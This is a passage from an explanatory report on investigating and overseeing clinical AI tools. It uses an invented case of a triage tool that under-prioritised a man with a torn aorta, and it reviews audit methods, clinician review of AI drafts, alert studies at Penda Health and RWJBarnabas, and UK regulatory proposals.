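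That finding is correct and useful, but the chain of causes leaves out other conditions that may have mattered. For example, nobody had the job of checking on waiting patients, and a check at 20:00 might have rescued the man whatever the software did. Critics say that root cause analysis imposes a straight line of causes on events that don't have one. A human factors specialist raised this objection with HSSIB about manufacturers of prescribing software, several of which still use the method during development.

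Root cause analysis is also meant to examine more than the nurse's actions. The old NHS definition, quoted in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, already required investigators to look beyond individuals to the circumstances they worked in. Part of the criticism is therefore about how people applied the method rather than the method itself.

In August 2022 the NHS published a replacement for its old rules, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which is now mandatory for hospitals and other services under the standard NHS contract. It promotes systems-based investigation and lets organisations choose a response in proportion to what they might learn. Its toolkit includes a framework called SEIPS, which directs attention to six parts of a work system. The manager's findings fit into it as follows:

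| Part of the system | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|
| People | The nurse believed that new notes changed the score |
| Tasks | Triage left about three minutes for each patient |
| Tools and technology | The tool scored once and its suggestion appeared already selected |
| Internal environment | The man sat where the triage nurse could not see him |
| Organisation | No one had to recheck waiting patients, and training had not covered rescoring |
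| External environment | A nearby hospital was diverting ambulances |

Working out how the findings in the table interact is harder than filling it in. HSSIB's interviewees said that inexperienced investigators tend to put findings into separate "buckets" without considering how they interact. Here, the interactions explain more than any single row does. A tool that scores each patient only once is less dangerous in a department that rechecks everyone hourly, and a missing recheck matters more when a nurse believes the software is already rechecking patients.

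Few investigators have had much practice. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course on systems-based investigation and 6,598 had completed it. For most people who attended HSSIB's support sessions, the course was their only training in these methods. Investigations are harder when they involve several organisations. If the man had first used an online symptom checker and then called an ambulance, three organisations might hold information about his case. HSSIB found that regional NHS bodies have not always been able to coordinate such investigations.

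### Running the case again

The manufacturer still has a copy of Saturday's version, so its engineers can run the man's data through it again. They repeat each run 20 times because the tool uses a language model to process the nurse's text and its output may vary. With the original information, the tool suggests level 4 every time. With the 18:40 note added, it suggests level 2 every time.

The model could recognise the classic description, but the product never supplied it to the model, so retraining would not fix the problem. A fault in how software and staff exchange information needs a different repair from a fault in the model. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, warn that people who don't understand AI systems may wrongly blame every error on the algorithm's design.

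The engineers then change one detail at a time, a technique that Liu and colleagues include under adversarial testing. When they replace "now eased" with "continuing" in the original form, the tool suggests level 3. The model apparently rates a case as less urgent when the pain has eased. This is reasonable for many illnesses but could be dangerous for a torn aorta, because the pain can fade while the tear remains. One patient's data can't show whether this is a general weakness, but the hospital can look for the same pattern in other patients.

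None of this requires access to the model's code. Liu and colleagues distinguish white-box audits, where the auditor can inspect the code and the model's internal settings, from black-box audits, where the auditor can only submit cases and receive results. Manufacturers rarely allow white-box access because they want to protect their intellectual property, but Liu and colleagues think testing new cases gives most of the same benefit. They want manufacturers to give hospitals a way to do it.

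A less helpful manufacturer could have stopped the investigation here. HSSIB heard that some makers of prescribing software cited confidentiality and refused to share information before a contract was signed, and that hospitals sometimes had to agree to secrecy even afterwards. Several makers also considered themselves responsible for safety only until a hospital changed the settings. In the invented case, the hospital had chosen to have the suggested level already selected, so it and the manufacturer could easily disagree about whose fault that was. Ratwani said that electronic record suppliers' contracts typically leave liability with the hospital, and he sees the same happening with AI. A supplier protected in this way has less reason to help find a fault. A hospital is in a stronger position if it secures access to logs, old versions and a test system before it signs.

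If the hospital had waited until after Thursday's update, it could have run the man's data only through the new version. A level 3 suggestion from that version would be encouraging for future patients, but it would not show what happened on Saturday.

### What would have happened without the tool

The manager next has to estimate whether staff would have treated the man sooner without the tool. She gives ten triage nurses from another hospital the information recorded at 18:21, mixed in with 30 other cases, and doesn't tell them any of the outcomes. She can't rely on colleagues who know about the torn aorta, because almost all of them will say that they would have recognised it.

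Six of the ten nurses chose level 3 or a more urgent level, and four chose level 4. Patients at level 3 waited about 75 minutes that evening, so at that level a doctor would have seen the man at around 19:40, well before he collapsed. This suggests that he would probably have been seen earlier without the tool. But with only ten nurses, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would choose level 3 or a more urgent level runs from 26% to 88%. The ten nurses also had only the typed form, while the nurse on duty could see the man. A doctor who saw him at 19:40 might also have missed the tear.

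The interview provides stronger evidence. The nurse says that without the tool she would have changed the level herself at 18:40. If so, the tool's presence prevented a correction. But she knows what happened to the man, so hindsight may have influenced her answer. The manager can check her answer against records from before the hospital installed the tool, to see how often nurses raised a patient's level after adding important information.

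Some people disagree that a safety investigation should ask this kind of question. NHS England tells investigators not to use the word "cause", which lawyers associate with blame, and not to rank contributory factors by importance. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) graded investigation reports with a review tool that gives higher marks to reports that avoid counterfactual reasoning, meaning claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Yet NHS England describes a factor as contributory if the incident would probably not have happened without it, and applying that definition requires counterfactual reasoning.

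The rule makes most sense for statements such as "the nurse should have asked about back pain", which judge a person by knowledge that came later. Comparing care with and without the tool serves a different purpose, which is to help the hospital decide whether to keep using it. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* draws a parallel with drugs. Safety teams investigate whether a drug caused a suspected side effect, partly to avoid withdrawing a drug that did not and partly because another drug may be responsible. Similarly, a hospital that blames the wrong software could remove a useful tool and keep using the dangerous one.

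### Finding other patients

Scoring patients only once affected others besides this man, so a look-back review has to find everyone whose notes changed after the tool scored them, which the logs make possible. The hospital's group has used the tool on 20,000 patients with chest pain, and in 1,900 of those cases staff added information after the score. The engineers run all 1,900 again with the full notes, and the tool now puts 140 of them at level 2 or higher. Clinicians read those 140 records first and contact anyone who may still need treatment.

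The NHS has carried out a similar search because of a fault in prescribing software. Staff had recorded some patients with a penicillin allergy as allergic to penicillamine, a different drug that appears next to penicillin in alphabetical menus. Some of those patients then received penicillin-based antibiotics and had life-threatening reactions, and at least one died. A national alert in 2025 told organisations to find the affected patients and correct their records. HSSIB points out that a hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, about six years before the alert.

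Searching for a known fault will not reveal faults that nobody has suspected. The medical algorithmic audit that Liu and colleagues propose is a way to look for those. It adapts a general method for auditing AI and has five stages:

1. Scoping: define what the tool is for and what harm it could do.
2. Mapping: set out how the tool and the clinical work fit together, and rank the ways in which they could fail.
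3. Artifact collection: gather the data, the model's documentation and earlier test results.
4. Testing: examine the errors, compare groups of patients and try difficult cases.
5. Reflection: decide how to reduce the risks and when to audit again.

At the mapping stage, auditors can score each risk by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how likely staff are to detect it in time. Auditors of software that detects hip fractures scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, with a frequency score of 4 meaning several times a day. They left out detection because staff could not easily notice most of the risks. The combined scores help a hospital decide which risks to deal with first. Liu and colleagues stress that the scores don't measure safety, so a hospital can't choose a cut-off below which a tool counts as safe.

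In the hip-fracture audit, the software was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. Looking through the errors, the auditors noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled all such cases in the data and found that the software was wrong in 50% of them. A high error rate in a small group can have little effect on the overall rate. For example, if 10 of 1,000 scans show abnormal bones and the software gets 5 of them wrong, those make up only 5 of the 25 errors in total.

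An overall performance figure can also hide failures in the patients who most need the tool. Liu and colleagues describe a model built to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its area under the curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise the treatment. It performed worse on patients whose condition a doctor might not have discovered yet. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness because it relied on evidence that doctors were already acting.

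Comparing many groups will produce some false leads. If an auditor tests 20 groups in which the tool works equally well, using the usual 5% significance level, on average one will look different by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat such results as suspicions to confirm in a larger sample. The hospital group should do the same with patients whose pain has eased, since it noticed that pattern in only one man.

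### Why auditors must look at patients the tool did not flag

Auditing is harder in live use because the hospital often doesn't know the correct answer for each patient. It knows most about the people the tool ranked as urgent, because doctors examined them quickly. Suppose that the tool's results for the 20,000 patients with chest pain were as follows:

| | Torn aorta | No torn aorta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
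| Ranked urgent | 6 | 7,994 | 8,000 |
| Ranked low | 4 | 11,996 | 12,000 |

An auditor who reads only the 8,000 urgent records will find six torn aortas and many false alarms, but none of the four misses, which are all among the non-urgent records. The audit would give the same result if the tool had missed none or 40, so it cannot measure sensitivity.

Reading all 12,000 low-ranked records would take too long, but the auditor can take a random sample. If the sample contains no misses, a simple formula called the rule of three gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible. Let p be the true share of low-ranked patients with a missed torn aorta. The chance that one random record contains no miss is 1 − p, and the chance that n records contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

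(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Records reviewed without finding a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A hospital that reviews 100 records and finds no misses has therefore ruled out only a very high miss rate. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 reviews with no misses found. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, or about three months for one full-time clinician. If the reviewers find a single miss, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of records reviewed. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only 80%, 3,000 reviews with no misses found rule out only a rate of 1 in 800.

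Even 3,000 reviews may be too few for a rare disease. In the invented hospital group, 3,000 reviews would cover a quarter of the low-ranked patients, so each of the four misses has a three-in-four chance of being left out. The chance of leaving out all four is 0.75⁴, or 32%. In that case, the auditors would find no misses and correctly report a rate below 1 in 1,000, although the tool had failed to flag four of the ten patients with torn aortas.

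For rare conditions, the hospital group can learn more by starting from the diagnosis. Scan reports, operation records and death certificates should identify most of the ten patients, and the auditors can look up how the tool ranked each of them. This takes a few hours and reveals the four misses. This search can't find a patient whose torn aorta no one diagnosed, so the auditors should also check low-ranked patients who died or returned to hospital soon after their visit. The random sample remains useful for finding missed conditions that nobody thought to search for.

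Ten cases is also a very small sample. If three of the four missed patients had pain that had eased, the hospital group would have good reason to investigate further, but it could not reliably estimate the error rate for such patients.

### Whether to restrict or suspend the tool

The hospital must protect other patients before these results arrive. On Monday, when it knows only that the tool gave a low priority to a man with a torn aorta, it tells nurses to set the triage level for patients with chest pain themselves. It can lift this temporary restriction if the investigation finds that the tool was not at fault.

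According to Liu and colleagues, a hospital has three main choices once it has gathered the evidence: continue using the tool with more human oversight, limit or modify its use, or withdraw it. Excluding some patients works only if staff can recognise them before the tool produces a result. Patients with chest pain are easy to recognise, but those with an unusual form of the disease are harder. Liu and colleagues also worry that groups excluded because the tool works badly for them could receive worse care, unless the alternative is just as good.

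Withdrawing the tool also carries risks. A department that has relied on it for two years may have fewer experienced triage nurses than before, and the tool may have been recognising other patients whom staff would miss. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns that hospitals may switch off a system without trying to correct it, disrupting the work that depends on it.

Hospitals can make the decision easier by setting a hard-stop threshold in advance, a minimum level of performance below which they immediately stop using the tool. Liu and colleagues note that such thresholds are common for other medical devices. A threshold for torn aortas would not help the invented hospital group, because there are too few cases to notice a change within months. The group could instead count how many patients ranked at level 4 or 5 need intensive care within a day. There would be enough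 of these patients to track, although the count would include some who became ill after a correct assessment.

The invented group keeps excluding chest pain until the manufacturer changes the software to calculate a new score when notes are added. It reports the fault to the manufacturer and to a network such as ECRI's, in addition to any report the law requires. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors even when staff catch them in time, because other hospitals using the tool may lack the same safeguards.

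Investigations often end with weaker measures than these. Challinor and colleagues compared seven root cause analysis reports with seven systems-based reports from one English mental health trust. The systems-based reports scored higher for quality (an average of 1.73 out of 2, compared with 1.09), involved patients and families more, and made more than twice as many recommendations. But most recommendations in both groups were administrative controls, such as new procedures and reminders, which the researchers rated as the least effective kind. Only about one in 20 in either group was a change to an IT system. With so few reports from a single trust, these proportions may not hold elsewhere, and the study did not measure whether any recommendation prevented harm.

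The manager in the invented case could have ended the investigation by reminding nurses to review the level whenever they add a note. That would have been easy, but the next nurse with 43 people waiting would have had to remember it.

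## Clinician review, escalation and second checks: what has been measured

The most common safeguard for clinical AI is a clinician who checks each output before it affects a patient. Like reminding nurses to look again, this relies on a person to catch the software's errors. Researchers have measured how often such checks fail and have tested two alternatives: software that checks the clinician's work, and alerts that go straight to a team whose job is to respond.

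### Physicians who checked AI-drafted replies

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 simulated messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-generated draft reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

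- a typing error in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

Most physicians missed most of the errors. The table combines figures from Medical Economics and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which summarizes the 2025 paper by Biro and colleagues.

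| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians who sent at least one reply with an error | 19 of 20 |
| Average share of the four errors that a physician missed | 66.6% |
| Physicians who missed any given error | At least 13 of 20 |
| Physicians who missed the ketoacidosis | 15 of 20 |
| Physicians who sent a given faulty draft without any edits | 7 to 9 of 20 |

MedStar's Raj Ratwani gave a higher figure at the event that Healthcare Innovation covered, saying that 75% of physicians miss the error in such a message. That figure is from the ketoacidosis case, while the average across all four errors was two-thirds.

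At least 13 physicians missed each error, and at most 9 sent the faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited other parts of the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count these physicians as careful even though they missed the error.

All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have overlooked the clot or the ketoacidosis unaided, though some probably would have. But with the drug name and the vaccination advice, the draft introduced a mistake that the physician might never have made.

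### Why reviewers miss errors

The researchers suggested several reasons but didn't vary the conditions to test them. One is that most of the drafts were sound. People watch a reliable machine less closely, and seeing 14 sound drafts may have led the physicians to expect the others to be sound too. If this is right, real clinics could do worse than the simulation, where more than one draft in five was faulty. If a physician answers 30 messages a day and one draft in 100 contains a serious error, the physician will encounter such an error about once every three working days, after roughly 100 checks that found nothing.

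Another reason is that a wrong draft can read well and seem plausible. The reply about the child with ketoacidosis was plausible because stomach viruses are common in children. To catch the error, the physician had to set the draft aside and work out the diagnosis from the message. The researchers say this is harder because people favour answers that agree with their first impression and struggle to see another explanation once they have one that works.

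Workload is the third. Physicians adopt these tools because they have too many messages, and 80% of those in the simulation said the drafts reduced their mental effort. Some of the effort saved may have been the effort of checking the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, points out that a physician who finds and repairs every mistake may lose the time that the draft was supposed to save. Hospitals that buy such a tool to save time therefore rely on physicians' checks, which work best when the tool saves less time.

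The physicians' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. After the exercise, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Ratwani concluded that people are generally bad at this kind of vigilance and that a human reviewer is not always an appropriate safeguard.

### Software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician sees the patient first and makes the decisions, and a language model checks the notes for mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

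Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool, AI Consult, works. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees only a tick.
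- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- Red means a safety problem. A message fills the screen, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

The clinician may acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. If the clinician does change something, the model checks the notes again.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. At first it ran the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians may also start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. In early tests, missing parts of the patient's history triggered too many red alerts, so Penda made the threshold for them more lenient.

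Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from January to April 2025, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. For the other half, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, from March, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

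The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to about 29%, so the tool prevented an error in roughly one visit in 18.

Showing clinicians the alerts made little difference at first. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The 6% reduction in diagnostic errors that month was not statistically significant. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians also learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts, and the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%.

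A green verdict gave limited reassurance. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final verdict on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red.

The study's main result is less certain because the physicians judged written notes rather than the consultations themselves, and because they often disagreed. If an alert prompted a clinician to write down a finding they had already considered, the notes would improve but the care would not. The largest reduction (32%) was in history-taking errors, which is consistent with this possibility. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was only 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

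### Fewer errors, but no measurable benefit to patients

A randomised trial of the same tool began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

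Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was compatible with no effect. The direction probably changed because patients were unevenly split between the groups within clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

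The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, and a trial of this size would probably not detect that difference. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

A third of visits had a diagnostic error but only one in 50 had a treatment failure, perhaps because many primary care patients recover whatever the diagnosis and some errors take longer than 14 days to cause harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". Nobody can verify what she would have done without the tool,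 but if she is right, it prevented a serious miss that a telephone call two weeks later might not have revealed.

The control group may also have performed better than clinicians who had never used AI Consult. Some of its members had probably used AI Consult in the earlier rollout, and if the habits they learned lasted, the difference between the groups would have shrunk. A configuration mistake also gave a few of them access during the trial.

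A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, so we can tell whether the clinicians or the software was wrong.

| Panel's finding on 1,000 red alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it in part | 573 |
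| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision justified | 284 |
| Clinician's decision not justified | 716 |

Clinicians followed the advice only partly, or not at all, in 805 cases. At least 521 of those decisions were unjustified, even if the panel had also faulted all 195 clinicians who followed the advice fully. Staff at Penda were usually wrong to dismiss an alert because the red alerts were so often correct, unlike in the invented hospital with 60 alerts and 8 ill patients, where staff were usually right to dismiss one. The trial used none of the coaching or peer comparison that had halved unresolved alerts a few months earlier.

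Clinicians still need to be able to refuse the adviser's recommendations. With 42 unsafe alerts in 1,000, a rule that forced everyone to comply would also have done harm. A separate safety review had already found harmful recommendations from the adviser, more than half of which reached the final notes.

### Alerts that go straight to a response team

At Penda, the warning goes to the person who may have made the mistake, whereas RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its warnings to someone else. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates how likely a ward patient is to become critically ill.

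Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes the alert rules. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. Scores below 30 are green, scores from 30 to 59 are yellow, and higher scores are red. When a score turns red, the software sends a message to the mobile devices of the rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to patients on the wards. RWJBarnabas considered alerting the bedside nurse or the attending physician but chose this team instead, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*.

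The software withholds the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the previous six hours. This prevents repeated messages about one patient. But if staff dismiss a sepsis alert as false and the patient then deteriorates for another reason within six hours, the software will withhold the new message.

The study covered 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals. After the rollout, the response team saw 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the alerts caused this reduction, though Pennic writes that they "drove" it.

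The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk. Measured differences between the two groups of patients therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent benefit, and unmeasured differences may account for more.

The rollout could also have changed who counted as high-risk. Suppose nurses, aware of the new system, measured vital signs more often and caught more brief peaks in the score. If 1,000 patients crossed the threshold before the rollout and 231 of them died, adding 242 patients who had only brief peaks and survived would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without saving anyone. Adjusting for risk would remove some of this effect. Deaths among all patients on the wards would be a better test, because they are counted whether or not the patient crossed the threshold.

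The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The team saw 12 more of every 100 high-risk patients, and the adjusted figures imply about 3 fewer deaths per 100. If the extra visits explained the whole benefit, they would have saved one life for every three or four patients seen, a rate few treatments in medicine achieve. The alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have visited anyway, which would make the figure more believable, but other changes probably contributed. The group was completing its move to Epic's record system at around the same time. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team.

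These figures exclude patients who deteriorated without entering the red band. The researchers are now studying patients whose scores rise quickly, hoping to reach them before their scores enter that band.

### Stronger evidence from other hospitals

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a better method to study the same index on four general medicine units of one academic hospital. Alerts there went to nurses and physicians, who followed an agreed procedure together. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are about equally ill, but only the first sets off alerts. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert and the response to it are the most likely cause.

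*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that, among 9,938 patients, the share who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest fell by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate applies best to patients near the threshold and provides little information about the sickest.

This hospital counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas treated more visits by the team as the purpose of the system. Both choices make sense, because the early action can be the call itself or something ward staff do that makes the call unnecessary. But a hospital can't use the number of team activations to judge an alert unless it has decided beforehand whether it wants more or fewer.

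Two randomised trials have found fewer deaths. NEJM Journal Watch describes one that compared hospital units with and without a warning system based on nurses' notes, across 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were more common in units with the system. The system draws on how closely nurses are watching a patient, so it partly picks up suspicions that staff already have. Picking up staff suspicions made the first Epic sepsis model seem better at detecting sepsis than it was. Here it may be useful, because the system passes a nurse's worry to people who can act on it, and the trial measured deaths rather than the accuracy of predictions.

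In the other trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, software read electrocardiograms and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The interval's upper limit is close to 1, so the true benefit could be very small.

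Alerts to the treating physician can therefore work, and RWJBarnabas's decision to bypass that physician may not be essential. These studies used different models, patients and outcomes, so they can't show who should receive an alert. Researchers have compared models directly, as in Edelson, Churpek and colleagues' (2024) comparison of Epic's index with five other scores at seven hospitals. A similar comparison of recipients would use one model and randomly assign wards to alert the nurse, the physician or the team.

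### Who looks first and who can dismiss a warning

| | MedStar simulation | Penda | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks first | The AI, which drafts a reply | The clinician | The AI, every 15 minutes |
| Who gets a warning | No one | The same clinician | The rapid response team |
| What happens without a response | The reply stays unsent | A red alert blocks the next step until the clinician acknowledges it | Pennic describes no further step |
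| Who can set the AI's output aside | The physician | The clinician, alone | The team decides how to act |

Whether the clinician or the AI goes first affects which mistakes a patient is exposed to. A physician given a draft sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. A Penda clinician has already reached a diagnosis, so if the software fails to flag a mistake, the patient is roughly where they would have been without it, provided the clinician hasn't become careless because they expect a check. Penda's order is therefore safer in principle, but nobody has compared the two directly. It also takes more of the clinician's time than a draft does, and it can't be used when the tool's purpose is to decide which patients a clinician sees first.

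Each arrangement has a gap. Penda can be sure that a clinician has seen a red alert, but acknowledging it takes one click, and no colleague hears about a refusal until someone reviews the figures. RWJBarnabas messages the team on duty, which brings in someone new and avoids alerting a nurse who has gone home, but the alert may go unanswered if the whole team is busy with another patient. A sensible rule would pass an unanswered alert to a named second person after a fixed number of minutes, but none of these studies measured the effect of such a rule.

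### Rules that remain proposals

In the invented case of the man with the torn aorta, the tool scored him once and no one checked him again. Timed reassessment is the obvious remedy. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) describes a test of it in a computer simulation of an Indian outpatient department with six doctors and 368 invented patients. Every five minutes, the AI system looked for patients who were getting worse and moved them up the queue. It could also use the medical histories of 120 patients.

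| Average wait in minutes | First come, first served | Fixed rules, applied once on arrival | AI with reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 36.1 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| High urgency | 31.8 | 1.1 | 52.2 |
| Medium urgency | 32.5 | 9.0 | 102.2 |
| Low urgency | 33.8 | 86.0 | 142.4 |

Critical patients saw a doctor sooner under the simple rules than under the AI. The comparison is partly unfair to the AI, because the rules never changed a patient's urgency level, so patients who became critical while waiting still counted as low or medium urgency. But the longer waits also point to a real difficulty, because reassessment increased the number of high-urgency patients from 36 to about 178 while the number of doctors stayed at six. Patients in that group waited 52 minutes on average, longer than if the department had ignored urgency.

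Gupta and colleagues chose the patients' deterioration rates and used a stand-in for the language model in the repeated runs, so the simulation can't show whether the software would recognise a real patient who was getting worse. But it suggests that a department that rechecks patients needs either spare staff or a way to lower a patient's urgency level after raising it.

A second opinion seems most valuable when a nurse wants to lower a patient's urgency. Under a senior confirmation rule, a nurse could raise urgency alone but would need a more experienced colleague to agree before lowering it or dismissing an alert. None of the studies above tested this rule. In the invented hospital with 60 alerts and 8 ill patients, suppose that staff want to dismiss 50 alerts, including 2 for patients who are ill. At three minutes per alert, a senior clinician would need two and a half hours to review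 all 50 in order to find those 2 patients.

The senior clinician may also miss them. In the MedStar simulation, 15 of 20 physicians overlooked the child's ketoacidosis. If a hospital had picked two of the 20 at random, the chance that both had missed it would be 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%. This assumes that the two worked separately. A senior who can see that a colleague has already dismissed the alert may be more inclined to agree, so the rule would probably work better if the senior saw the patient's details before the colleague's decision.

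A hospital could test either rule without risk to patients by copying the silent mode that Penda used for its comparison group. The software would record each time the rule would have called a senior or triggered a recheck, without telling anyone. After a few weeks, the hospital would know how many extra reviews to expect in a shift, and it could look up what happened to the patients whose alerts staff had dismissed.

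## What regulators require and propose

A hospital can adopt a reassessment rule or a senior confirmation rule on its own. Whether anyone can require it to do so, or require a manufacturer to repair a faulty tool, depends on the country and on whether its law counts the software as a medical device. The UK, the EU and the US set different criteria for this, and all three worked on their rules in 2026.

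### The UK Commission's proposals

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

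The Commission mainly objects that the present rules suit products that stay the same after approval. AI products may change often, and their performance depends on the data, staff and routines around them. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are in class I, the lowest-risk class, because their manufacturers put them there, so little is known about their risks. Babylon's chatbot was a class I device. The Commission thinks some class I AI products need more than self-registration before anyone uses them.

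One recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first run under close supervision at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for it. If it performed safely there, the MHRA would give it a fuller authorisation.

A supervised trial should expose frequent faults early, but it would be a weak test for rare misses. In the invented hospital group, 10 of 20,000 patients with chest pain had a torn aorta, and the triage tool missed four of them. A trial on 2,000 such patients would include about one torn aorta, and the tool would have roughly a two-in-three chance of missing none. Staff who know the tool is on trial may also check its output more carefully than they will two years later.

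The Commission therefore also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and would have a set way to tell the regulator when performance declined. Updates would follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA already uses. In the plan, the manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what limits it will keep to. It can then make those changes without a new approval each time. A plan for a triage tool might allow retraining on data from newer patients provided that sensitivity for heart attacks stayed above an agreed level.

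Measuring that sensitivity requires the records of patients the tool did not flag. The hospital has these records, but the manufacturer usually doesn't. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* predicts that lifecycle monitoring will mean more work for the organisations that use AI. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to do it.

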